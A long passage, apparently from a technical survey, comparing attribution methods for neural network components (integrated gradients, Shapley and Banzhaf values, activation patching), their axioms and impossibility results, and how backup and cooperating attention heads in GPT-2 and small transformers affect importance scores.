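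Integrated gradients is itself a limit of Shapley values. If we divide the change in each of n components into k small steps and treat each step as a separate player, a random order of the nk players moves the components forward in small, mixed steps. As k grows, almost every order stays close to the straight line on which all components advance together, and for a smooth metric, each component's total score converges to its integrated gradients score. Game theorists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value, from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley on games with a continuum of players.

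Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree when the metric is multilinear, meaning that it has no powers higher than one in any component. The AND and OR gates are multilinear, which is why the joint path within a layer gave each of their components 1/2. The two measures also agree when the metric is a sum of smooth functions of single components. Hama and colleagues extend this to products that apply the same function to each of their components, such as h(a)h(b), and to sums of such products. The product a²b doesn't qualify, because it squares a but not b.

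Attention and normalisation are not multilinear, so in a transformer integrated gradients and Shapley values agree at best approximately. On a physics problem with 16 input variables, Hama and colleagues found that a version of integrated gradients ranked the variables almost as well as exact Shapley values did. But they constructed their game to be provably close to multilinear over most of its range when there are many variables, and no such result covers the activations of a language model.

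### DeepSHAP and expected gradients

DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, approximates Shapley values without running any coalitions. It computes them for one small step of the network at a time and combines the results from the output back to the input, much as a backward pass combines derivatives. The scores depend on how the network arranges its computation, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with x₁x₂x₃, where each input goes from 0 to 1 and has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, DeepSHAP gives 1/2 to x₃ and 1/2 to the product, which it splits equally between x₁ and x₂. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

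Expected gradients replaces the single baseline of integrated gradients with many. At each step it draws a baseline from a dataset and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline. The average of these products converges to integrated gradients averaged over the baselines. Averaging the Shapley value over baselines in the same way gives what Sundararajan and Najmi call the random baseline Shapley value. Expected gradients matches this value under the same conditions that make integrated gradients match the ordinary Shapley value. For a²b with every baseline at 0, expected gradients still converges to 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b.

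### What each measure costs

The table gives the approximate number of passes for one pair of prompts, n components and a model with L layers. It leaves out the runs that store clean and reference activations, except for methods that need little else. The symbol m is the number of points on the path for integrated gradients, commonly 5 to 50, and the number of random draws for the sampling methods, which may need thousands. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) describes Owen sampling, in which each draw picks a random subset at a given t and then switches each component in turn.

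| Measure | Forward passes | Backward passes | What it computes or estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | n | 0 | Effect of replacing each component alone |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | First-order estimate of that effect |
| AtP* | under 4 | L + 1, or about half with reuse | The same, with fewer false negatives |
| Second-order correction, one component at a time | 2 | 1, plus n Hessian-vector products | Second-order estimate of that effect |
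| Integrated gradients, single-component path | mn | mn | The same effect, with its sign reversed |
| Integrated gradients, joint path within each layer | mL | mL | Aumann–Shapley value within the layer |
| Integrated gradients, all gates together | m | m | Aumann–Shapley value over all components |
| Conductance | m | m | Share of the change along the input's path |
| EAP-IG | m | m | Average gradient times activation change |
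| Expected gradients | m | m | Aumann–Shapley value averaged over baselines |
| DeepSHAP, one baseline | 2 | 1 (modified) | Layer-by-layer approximation of the Shapley value |
| Exact Shapley value | 2ⁿ | 0 | Average over all orders |
| Permutation sampling | mn | 0 | Shapley value |
| Owen sampling | m(n + 1) | 0 | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | m | 0 | Shapley value |
| Random half-size subsets | m | 0 | Banzhaf value |
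| Subsampling with a small p | m | 0 | Close to the effect of replacing each component alone |

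## Whether the axioms single out the right measure

More samples or integration steps make a Shapley value or an integrated gradient more accurate, but they can't show that it measures importance. Researchers usually support that claim with an argument from axioms. For the components of a network, it goes like this:

1. Importance scores should satisfy completeness, symmetry, the null player property (called dummy above) and linearity (called additivity above).
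2. Only one rule satisfies all four axioms.
3. Therefore that rule measures importance.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) makes this argument for units inside a network.

The effect of removing a single component, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), satisfies three of the four axioms. It is zero for a null player and equal for two components that contribute equally to every coalition, and the effect on a sum of metrics is the sum of the effects on each. The Banzhaf value satisfies the same three axioms. Only completeness rules out these two measures, so the case for preferring Shapley values to single interventions depends on completeness.

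### Why should importance add up?

Completeness makes sense in Shapley's original problem, because a team that earns 100 has exactly 100 to pay out. Sundararajan and Najmi extend it to models by defining attribution as apportioning the whole change in the output. But finding out what happens when a head is removed is a different task.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no reason to expect the importance of a statistical model's input features to add up when the features interact. They also ask why a feature's score should depend on every possible submodel, when most submodels predict badly. The same objection applies to networks with half of their heads replaced. They prefer a modified version of a measure that leaves out one feature and refits the model. The basic form of this measure is easy to interpret as the increase in prediction error, whereas it is unclear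 what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

The best reason to want completeness is that a complete measure can't give every component a zero when the metric has changed. Intervening on one component of the OR gate at a time gives both a zero, whereas the Shapley value gives each ½. But the Banzhaf value also gives each ½, and it is not complete in general. Both values avoid the zeros by measuring each component's effect with the other one missing, which a measure can do without being complete.

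A complete rule can also give a score of 0 to components that affect the metric. Suppose the metric is 1 when exactly one of A and B is intact and 0 otherwise. The metric is 0 with both intact and with both replaced, so completeness makes the scores sum to 0, and symmetry makes them equal. Every complete and symmetric rule therefore gives both components a score of 0, although removing either one alone changes the metric by 1. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a related problem for Shapley values of input features, with models in which a relevant feature scores 0 while the remaining features do not.

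Other axioms lead to other measures. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) replaces completeness with three requirements: a feature must score at least as much as its contribution to the full set, removing other features must never raise its score, and scores must be as small as the first two requirements allow. The only measure that satisfies them is the feature's largest contribution to any coalition. The Shapley value, which averages contributions, is also the only measure that satisfies its own axioms, so uniqueness alone is no reason to prefer one measure to the other.

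### Null players and redundant components

The null player property guarantees a score of zero only for components that contribute nothing to *any* coalition. The components of the OR gate, for example, are not null players, even though removing one alone has no effect.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example with three input features. X₁ influences X₂, which influences X₃, which influences the outcome Y, with independent noise added at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ don't help to predict Y. But their Shapley values are 1/3 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃, because both help when X₃ is missing. A researcher who looks for redundant features by checking for Shapley values of zero can therefore miss them.

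Zheng and Raskutti propose taking a feature's smallest contribution to any coalition instead of the average. This is zero exactly when the feature is redundant, provided that contributions are never negative and that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one. The AND gate violates the second condition, which they call null monotonicity, because A adds nothing on its own but adds 1 when B is intact. They also suggest applying the method to attention heads and sparse autoencoder features. Heads that work only in combination would violate null monotonicity too, and Held and Yang found that some heads have negative contributions, which violates the first condition.

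The table gives the score of each component in the two gates.

| Rule | AND gate | OR gate | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one component | 1 | 0 | Completeness |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | Completeness, with three or more components |
| Largest contribution | 1 | 1 | Completeness and linearity |
| Smallest contribution | 0 | 0 | Completeness and linearity |

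### Symmetry and linearity

The symmetry axiom excludes any rule that uses the order in which components act. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops this axiom so that the score can reflect causal relations among the input features. The method averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so if one feature fully determines another, the cause gets all the credit.

The same rule does the opposite for components. Suppose head B passes on what head A computes, so that the metric is 1 when both are intact and 0 otherwise. Adding A first changes nothing, because B's output is still at its baseline. Adding B then raises the metric to 1, so the later head gets all the credit. With input features, knowing the cause also reveals the effect, but restoring an early head does not change the metric while a later one is still overwritten.

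Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticize the linearity axiom in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. Without linearity, one could give zero to every component that has no effect and divide the total equally among the rest. This rule would be useless for a linear model, and Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some nonlinear ones. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same score, whatever its value.

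Whether equal scores are wrong depends on the intervention. Suppose the metric is the product AB, with A = 10, B = 0.1 and baselines of 0. Replacing either component with its baseline reduces the metric from 1 to 0, so equal scores are appropriate. Equal scores are misleading for small changes, because adding 0.1 to A raises the metric by 0.01, while adding 0.1 to B raises it by 1.

Linearity is at least convenient for components, because a component's score for a logit difference is its score for the right answer's logit minus its score for the wrong answer's. Patching effects are linear in the same way, so linearity is no reason to prefer attribution.

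### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Fixing the players, the baseline and the metric gives every coalition a definite value, so Shapley's theorem applies fully to components. However, Sundararajan and Najmi found an error in Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem for machine learning, which omitted the symmetry axiom as redundant. A rule that always adds the inputs in the same order, with x₃ last, satisfies the remaining axioms but gives x₃ all the credit for the product x₁x₂x₃. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a restricted form of symmetry restored.

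The four axioms do not single out one rule when activations can take intermediate values. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all four but divide a metric such as a²b differently. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many other rules also satisfy them.

Further axioms distinguish integrated gradients from the Shapley value. Both measures give scores that don't depend on the units of measurement. Integrated gradients also satisfies proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. The Shapley value instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input never lowers its score.

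Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can move in opposite directions as an input grows. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), both baselines are 0, and x₂ = 1. When x₁ rises from 0.5 to 5, its integrated gradients score falls from 0.5 to 0, because x₂ is now the smaller input all along the path. Its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Shapley values for inputs of 5 and 1, but their definition gives 0.5 each.) It isn't clear which behaviour a measure of importance should have.

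The original paper on integrated gradients also claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity and the null player property while giving the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this is false as stated. The claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. The theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction, and averages over such paths. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so negative scores are allowed, and methods using paths that reverse direction then also satisfy the axioms.

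For example, let the metric be M = AB, with A and B both going from 0 to 1. A path could raise A to 2 while B is 0, then raise B to 1, and finally lower A back to 1. A scores 0 on the way up and −1 on the way down, while B scores 2. The total is 1, as completeness requires. A's score is −1 even though raising A never lowers M on this path.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the metric never falls as components move from their baselines towards their clean values. For smooth models, the rules that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and the null player property are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The result extends to many networks with ReLU units, under technical conditions. Two other published uniqueness claims, including Sundararajan and Najmi's, had the same flaw,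 and the new axiom also repairs them.

The repaired theorem still allows a large family of rules, including both integrated gradients and the Shapley value. It may also exclude conductance, a measure designed for components. Conductance follows a layer's activations as the input moves, and an activation can overshoot its final value and come back, so the path is not always monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths are useful.

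Symmetry restricts the path only when two interchangeable inputs have the same baseline and final value, although it was claimed to pick the straight line out of all single paths. Lerma and Lucas (2021) examined this claim in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, and Lundstrom and colleagues credit them with pointing out that other single paths satisfy all the axioms and are easy to construct.

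Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a stricter symmetry axiom, which requires that swapping the values of two interchangeable inputs also swaps their scores. This axiom still does not single out one path. Let M = AB, and let (A, B) go from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The straight line gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5, while a path that moves A first gives them 0 and 2. A rule that uses the second path also satisfies the axiom, as long as it uses the mirror-image path when the values are swapped. Two attention heads almost never have identical activations, so in practice symmetry does little to determine the path.

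The choice of rule hardly matters if the metric is nearly linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that any rule with completeness, linearity and the null player property equals the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the rule also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the number of features times the model's greatest curvature. All such rules therefore agree with attribution patching when curvature is negligible, but can disagree otherwise. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the null player property too restrictive and build their own framework on linearity without them.

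### Many games for one model

The Shapley axioms constrain how to divide the value of a game, but they don't determine how to turn a model into a game, including which components count as players. Suppose the metric is 1 when heads A, B and C are all intact and 0 otherwise. Each head has a Shapley value of 1/3. If B and C count as one player because they are in the same layer, A's value rises to 1/2. The effect of patching A is the same in both cases. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with input features, where adding an exact copy of one feature changes the scores of the others.

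For input features, the main dispute is over what should replace the features outside a coalition. An *interventional* value function replaces them without regard to the kept features. A *conditional* one averages over inputs that share the kept values, so the replacements remain plausible.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability ½. To explain the input (1, 1), we split the amount by which the model's output exceeds its average, 1 − ½ = ½, between x₁ and x₂.

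| Features kept | None | x₁ | x₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional value | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional value | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

With the conditional values, each feature's Shapley value is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼, so x₂, which the model ignores, gets half of the credit. With the interventional values, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0. The Shapley value satisfies the null player property in both games, but x₂ isn't a null player in the conditional game, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

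Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is right because an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. Those who favour the conditional version want to detect proxies, such as a postcode that a model uses in place of race. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how all the features depend on one another, while interventional values depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone creates an input unlike any in the training data. Other researchers have exploited this dependence on impossible inputs to build models that discriminate on real inputs but have Shapley values that make them appear fair.

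*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead uses the causal relations among features to estimate each feature's total effect, which it divides into a direct and an indirect part. Because different value functions measure different things, the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper that reports Shapley scores name the value function it uses.

The dispute between conditional and interventional values mostly disappears for internal components. Researchers who patch a head want to know what it does to the output, and they can set its activation directly. If a head always had the same activation as an important one but no later component used it, conditional values would give it credit and interventional values would not. The causal relations are also known from the network's graph. Impossible inputs are still a problem, because replacing some heads while keeping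 others can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that complete and linear scores can be useless for answering certain questions about a model. These questions concern what happens when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value while the others stay fixed, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

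Let g₀ and g₁ be two possible behaviours in this range. A test looks at the attribution scores and decides between them, possibly with some randomness. Its specificity is the lowest probability of choosing g₀ for any model that behaves like g₀, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing g₁ for any model that behaves like g₁. The theorem states that, for every such test,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

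A coin toss that ignores the scores reaches exactly 1.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The scores are complete.
- They are linear in a weak sense. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of δ around the current value.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave like g₀ or g₁ within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units and a moderate size satisfy this.

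An example with one feature shows why it holds. Let the baseline be 0, the current value 1 and δ = 0.1. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Direction near 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Rising | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | Falling | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Rising | 0 |

The outputs follow straight lines between these points and continue in the same direction just beyond 1. The first two models have the same score, but their outputs move in opposite directions near 1. The first and third models are identical near 1 but have different scores. These mismatches arise because the score depends on the distant baseline, which is irrelevant to the question.

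The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks could be better behaved. Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe it as a result about what one can conclude when the assumptions are too general. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility using the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, for a range of baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the output between 25% and 50% of the time.

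They also tested whether attribution methods could predict how networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets respond to changes in a feature. The methods had to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley scores and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence against attribution, because the features were single pixels, which probably have little effect on the output alone.

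A better objection, for components, is that patching measures something different. In the one-feature example, the score is exactly the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline, so the theorem does not prevent the score from predicting that effect. The difficulty returns with several components, because the AND and OR gates have the same Shapley values but different patching effects. No test that uses only those scores can distinguish the two gates.

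Equally good models can rank correlated features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when they do, no single ranking that orders every pair of features can be faithful to all of them. This result has less bearing on components, because it concerns rankings that should hold across models, and a study of components usually concerns one trained network.

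Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. For a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether it responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Finding the effect of replacing one component with a known value takes a single patch.

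## Redundant and cooperating components

For the AND and OR gates, patching effects and attribution scores can disagree even when both are exact. With a third component that acts on its own, this disagreement can also reverse a ranking. In real models, both kinds of measure can miss important components for similar reasons.

### An example with three components

Let the metric be

M = 0.4c + (a + b − ab),

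where a, b and c are each 1 in the clean run and 0 at the baseline. The bracket is an OR gate, so a and b are backups for each other, while c adds 0.4 on its own. M is 1.4 in the clean run and 0 in the reference run.

Because c doesn't interact with a or b, a and b have the same scores as in the OR gate alone, and c scores 0.4 on every measure. Integrated gradients varies all three components together.

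If the bracket is replaced with ab, an AND gate, neither a nor b contributes anything without the other. The table gives the drop in M from noising and the rise from denoising.

| Measure | Backups: a | Backups: b | Backups: c | Partners: a | Partners: b | Partners: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Denoising | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
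| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

When a and b are backups, c ranks first under noising and last by attribution. When they are partners, the attributions give the same order as noising and the reverse of the order from denoising. The attribution scores don't distinguish the two networks, but noising and denoising together do, because a and b have a larger effect under denoising than under noising if they are backups and a smaller one if they are partners. The effect of c is the same under both.

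In both networks the attribution score is the average of the noising and denoising effects, but this no longer holds when three components interact. If any one of three components is enough to bring the output to 1, each has a noising effect of 0, a denoising effect of 1 and an attribution score of 1/3. Adding a third redundant component therefore moves all three below c in the ranking, since c scores 0.4.

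Noising and denoising one component at a time can also both miss components that integrated gradients and the Shapley value detect. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of three components are intact, or xy + xz + yz − 2xyz. Removing one component leaves two intact, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one when all three are missing leaves two missing, so the output stays at 0. Both effects are therefore 0 for every component, while integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each one 1/3.

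### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known backups in a real language model are in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the John-and-Mary task. Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped this circuit and found three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and eight backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

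To check that the backups cause this recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found it between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another attention layer's effect increased. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda estimate its size by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct answer's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for 0.3.

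Standard importance scores are poor at finding backups. Gong and colleagues tested how well several methods separate the eight backup heads from the other candidates. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Ranking by | AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 |
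| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect once the name movers are gone | 0.941 |

The method in the last row ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. For 141 candidates, that takes 282 ablations plus two shared reference runs.

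The gradient methods score low because they estimate the wrong quantity, not because they approximate it poorly. Gong and colleagues computed AtP* with and without the name movers and ranked heads by the change. This ranking identified backups with an AUC of 0.938, almost as well as real ablations do.

However, the researcher must already know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The method also seems less precise elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four groups of removed components, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair each head provided.

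Not every circuit has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, removed them and ran the search again. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing. A backup spread over many edges could still exist, since the search looked for small circuits.

### Repair or a standing counterweight

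The word "repair" suggests that a backup detects damage and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups do no such thing. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these core neurons in steps from their clean value (λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the right answer. For most of those parts, the contribution E followed a straight line:

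E(λ) = k + γλ.

A negative slope γ means the part contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. Of 81 downstream parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91. A part that switched on only after damage would instead have given a flat line followed by a bend.

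The OR gate behaves the same way. For any value of a between 0 and 1, the contribution of b is 1 − a, so it rises by as much as a falls. The gate needs no mechanism for detecting that a is missing.

This explanation probably covers some of the self-repair in GPT-2 too. Of the ten heads in the John-and-Mary circuit that Ahmad and colleagues could test, seven followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. But their main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and from parts they selected for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity. The lines also hold only between the core's two natural values. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the amount of apparent repair depends on how far an ablation moves the core, and therefore on the replacement value.

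### How far noising and denoising diverge

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the difference between the two interventions as an interaction term. If noising component n lowers the metric by N(n) and denoising raises it by D(n), then N(n) = D(n) + INT(n), where

INT(n) = M(clean) − M(clean, n ← reference) − M(reference, n ← clean) + M(reference).

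For component a, this is 1.4 − 1.4 − 1 + 0 = −1 when it has a backup and 1.4 − 0.4 − 0 + 0 = 1 when it has a partner. For component c, it is 0 in both cases.

They prove that the size of INT(n) is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses the component differs, and how curved the rest of the computation is. Interactions should therefore be small when the two prompts are very similar. Their measurements in GPT-2 small, which use real patches rather than gradient estimates, agree with this. The Spearman correlation between the noising and denoising rankings of heads was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the John-and-Mary task, it was 0.919 when the reference prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium,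 it was 0.15 when the reference prompt used unrelated names.

The disagreement includes important heads, not only those with near-zero effects, which can also lower a rank correlation. Restoring L9H9, a name mover, in the reference run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but removing it from the clean run lowers it by only 0.294, which ranks it 12th. The nine heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one does under denoising, because restoring one head has little effect while the heads it works with still have their reference values.

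A method that can't distinguish redundant components from cooperating ones could still do well on some benchmarks. InterpBench, for example, includes 129 transformers compiled from short programs, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of them, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component.

Comparing noising with denoising can show that a component interacts with other parts of the model, but it doesn't identify which parts. The term INT(n) combines the component's interactions with every other part, and positive and negative interactions can cancel. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) also concludes that patching one site at a time cannot in general show whether two particular heads interact.

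### Overdetermined effects and logic gates

Mueller distinguishes two kinds of redundancy with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, the effect is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. Backup heads are a case of preemption, because the active name movers reduce what the backups contribute.

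Mueller expects single ablations to find the active component but not its backup. If the backup compensated completely, they would find neither, and even in GPT-2, removing all three name movers causes a drop of only 0.28. Overdetermination is harder to find because no component stands out as the one to remove first. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of it in a large language model and thought that similar effects from different components would usually add together. The recommended search keeps a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

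In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this idea to sort a circuit's edges. They search for one circuit by noising and another of the same size by denoising. Edges found only by noising are inputs to AND gates, edges found only by denoising are inputs to OR gates, and edges found by both are additive. By this rule, c is additive in both networks above, while a and b are OR inputs in the network with backups and AND inputs in the network with partners.

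The AND, OR and additive labels in GPT-2 small were checked by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For additive edges, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

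Standard circuit searches miss inputs to OR gates in different ways. For an OR gate with inputs a and b, edge attribution patching finds neither, because the output's slope with respect to each is near zero in the intact network. A greedy search, which removes edges one at a time, keeps only one of the two edges. If it removes a first, b becomes necessary and stays in the circuit, so the order of the search determines which edge it keeps.

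The sorting mislabels some additive edges if one circuit is much larger than the other. Chen and colleagues also note that their rule doesn't capture other gates, such as XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Removing either input from the intact gate changes the output by 1, and so does restoring either input to the empty gate. A rule that uses only the size of each effect would call both edges additive, although removing both at once changes nothing. Keeping the sign of each effect would reveal the difference, because removing an XOR input raises the output instead of lowering it.

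### Ye's experiment with small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model has four layers, each with four heads and one MLP, making 20 components in total. Ye compared a gradient score for each component with the accuracy lost when the component's output is set to its mean. The Spearman correlation between the two averaged 0.72 over nine reversal models and 0.27 over ten sorting models, each trained from a different random seed. Individual sorting models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Setting the output to zero instead gave similar averages, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

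The gradient score is the norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's *weights*, adjusted for the number of weights and averaged over 50 batches. Unlike integrated gradients and attribution patching, it has no sign or baseline and doesn't use the change in activation that an ablation makes. The low correlation for sorting is therefore no evidence that either of those methods would rank these components badly.

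Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, ablating one of these reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the individual results predict.

That ratio, 43.8/3.1 = 14.1, divides the joint drop by the *mean* single drop. If the effects were additive, it would equal the number of components removed, so the joint drop should be compared with the sum of the single drops instead. Ye doesn't state how many components the joint ablation removed. The ten sorting models had 35 heads of this kind, or 3.5 per model on average. If the joint ablation removed all of them, the single drops would sum to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times as large. If it removed only two per model,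 as a separate pruning test did, the sum would be 6.2 points and the joint drop about seven times as large.

Either way, the joint damage exceeds the sum of the individual damages, as it would if the components were backups for one another. But some of the excess may come from the metric. Ye counts an answer as correct only if the whole list is right, so several small disturbances could together make many answers wrong even if no component backs up another.

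Ye concludes that the gradient overvalues these components, but the joint ablation suggests that single ablations undervalue them. In the pruning test on the sorting models, removing the top two gradient bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points, while removing the top two "hidden heroes", which rank at least six places lower by gradient than by ablation, lowered it by 13.9. For sorting, the gradient ranking was therefore the better guide to the effect of removing several components at once, much as the attributions rank a and b above c in the network with backups. Results varied widely between models, and on the reversal task, removing the hidden heroes caused the larger drop (36.4 points against 10.1).

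### Scores for pairs

A score for each pair of components can separate backups from partners directly. With v(S) as the value of a coalition S, the interaction of a and b is

Δ(a, b | S) = v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S).

This is −1 when a and b are backups and +1 when they are partners, whether or not S contains c. The interaction of a and c is always 0. The Shapley interaction index averages Δ over all sets S of other components, with weights like those of the Shapley value. It therefore distinguishes the two networks that the Shapley value scores identically.

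A negative index doesn't prove redundancy. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), which applies the index to input features, notes that a negative value can also come from components that work against each other. The two inputs of an XOR gate, for example, have an interaction of −2, although they cancel each other rather than act as backups.

Joint ablations also need careful interpretation because they reverse the sign of Δ. When S contains everything else, the damage from removing two components together, minus the sum of the separate damages, equals −Δ, which is +1 for backups and −1 for partners. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) interprets the sign the opposite way. Removing attention heads and MLP neurons together from AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, did 24% less damage than the sum of the damages from removing each alone, and the paper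 takes this as a sign of redundancy. One would expect such a shortfall from partners, for instance if the neurons process information from the heads. The paper describes the result as a single unreplicated measurement.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these excess damages between groups of heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this information to steer attention away from it. All 36 pairs with one head of each kind had a negative excess, as partners should. The results for backup heads were more mixed. Removing the name movers raised the noising effect of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backups that behave most like name movers had almost the same effect with or without the name movers, even though all four have a negative INT(n). A negative total interaction therefore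 doesn't identify the component that a head backs up.

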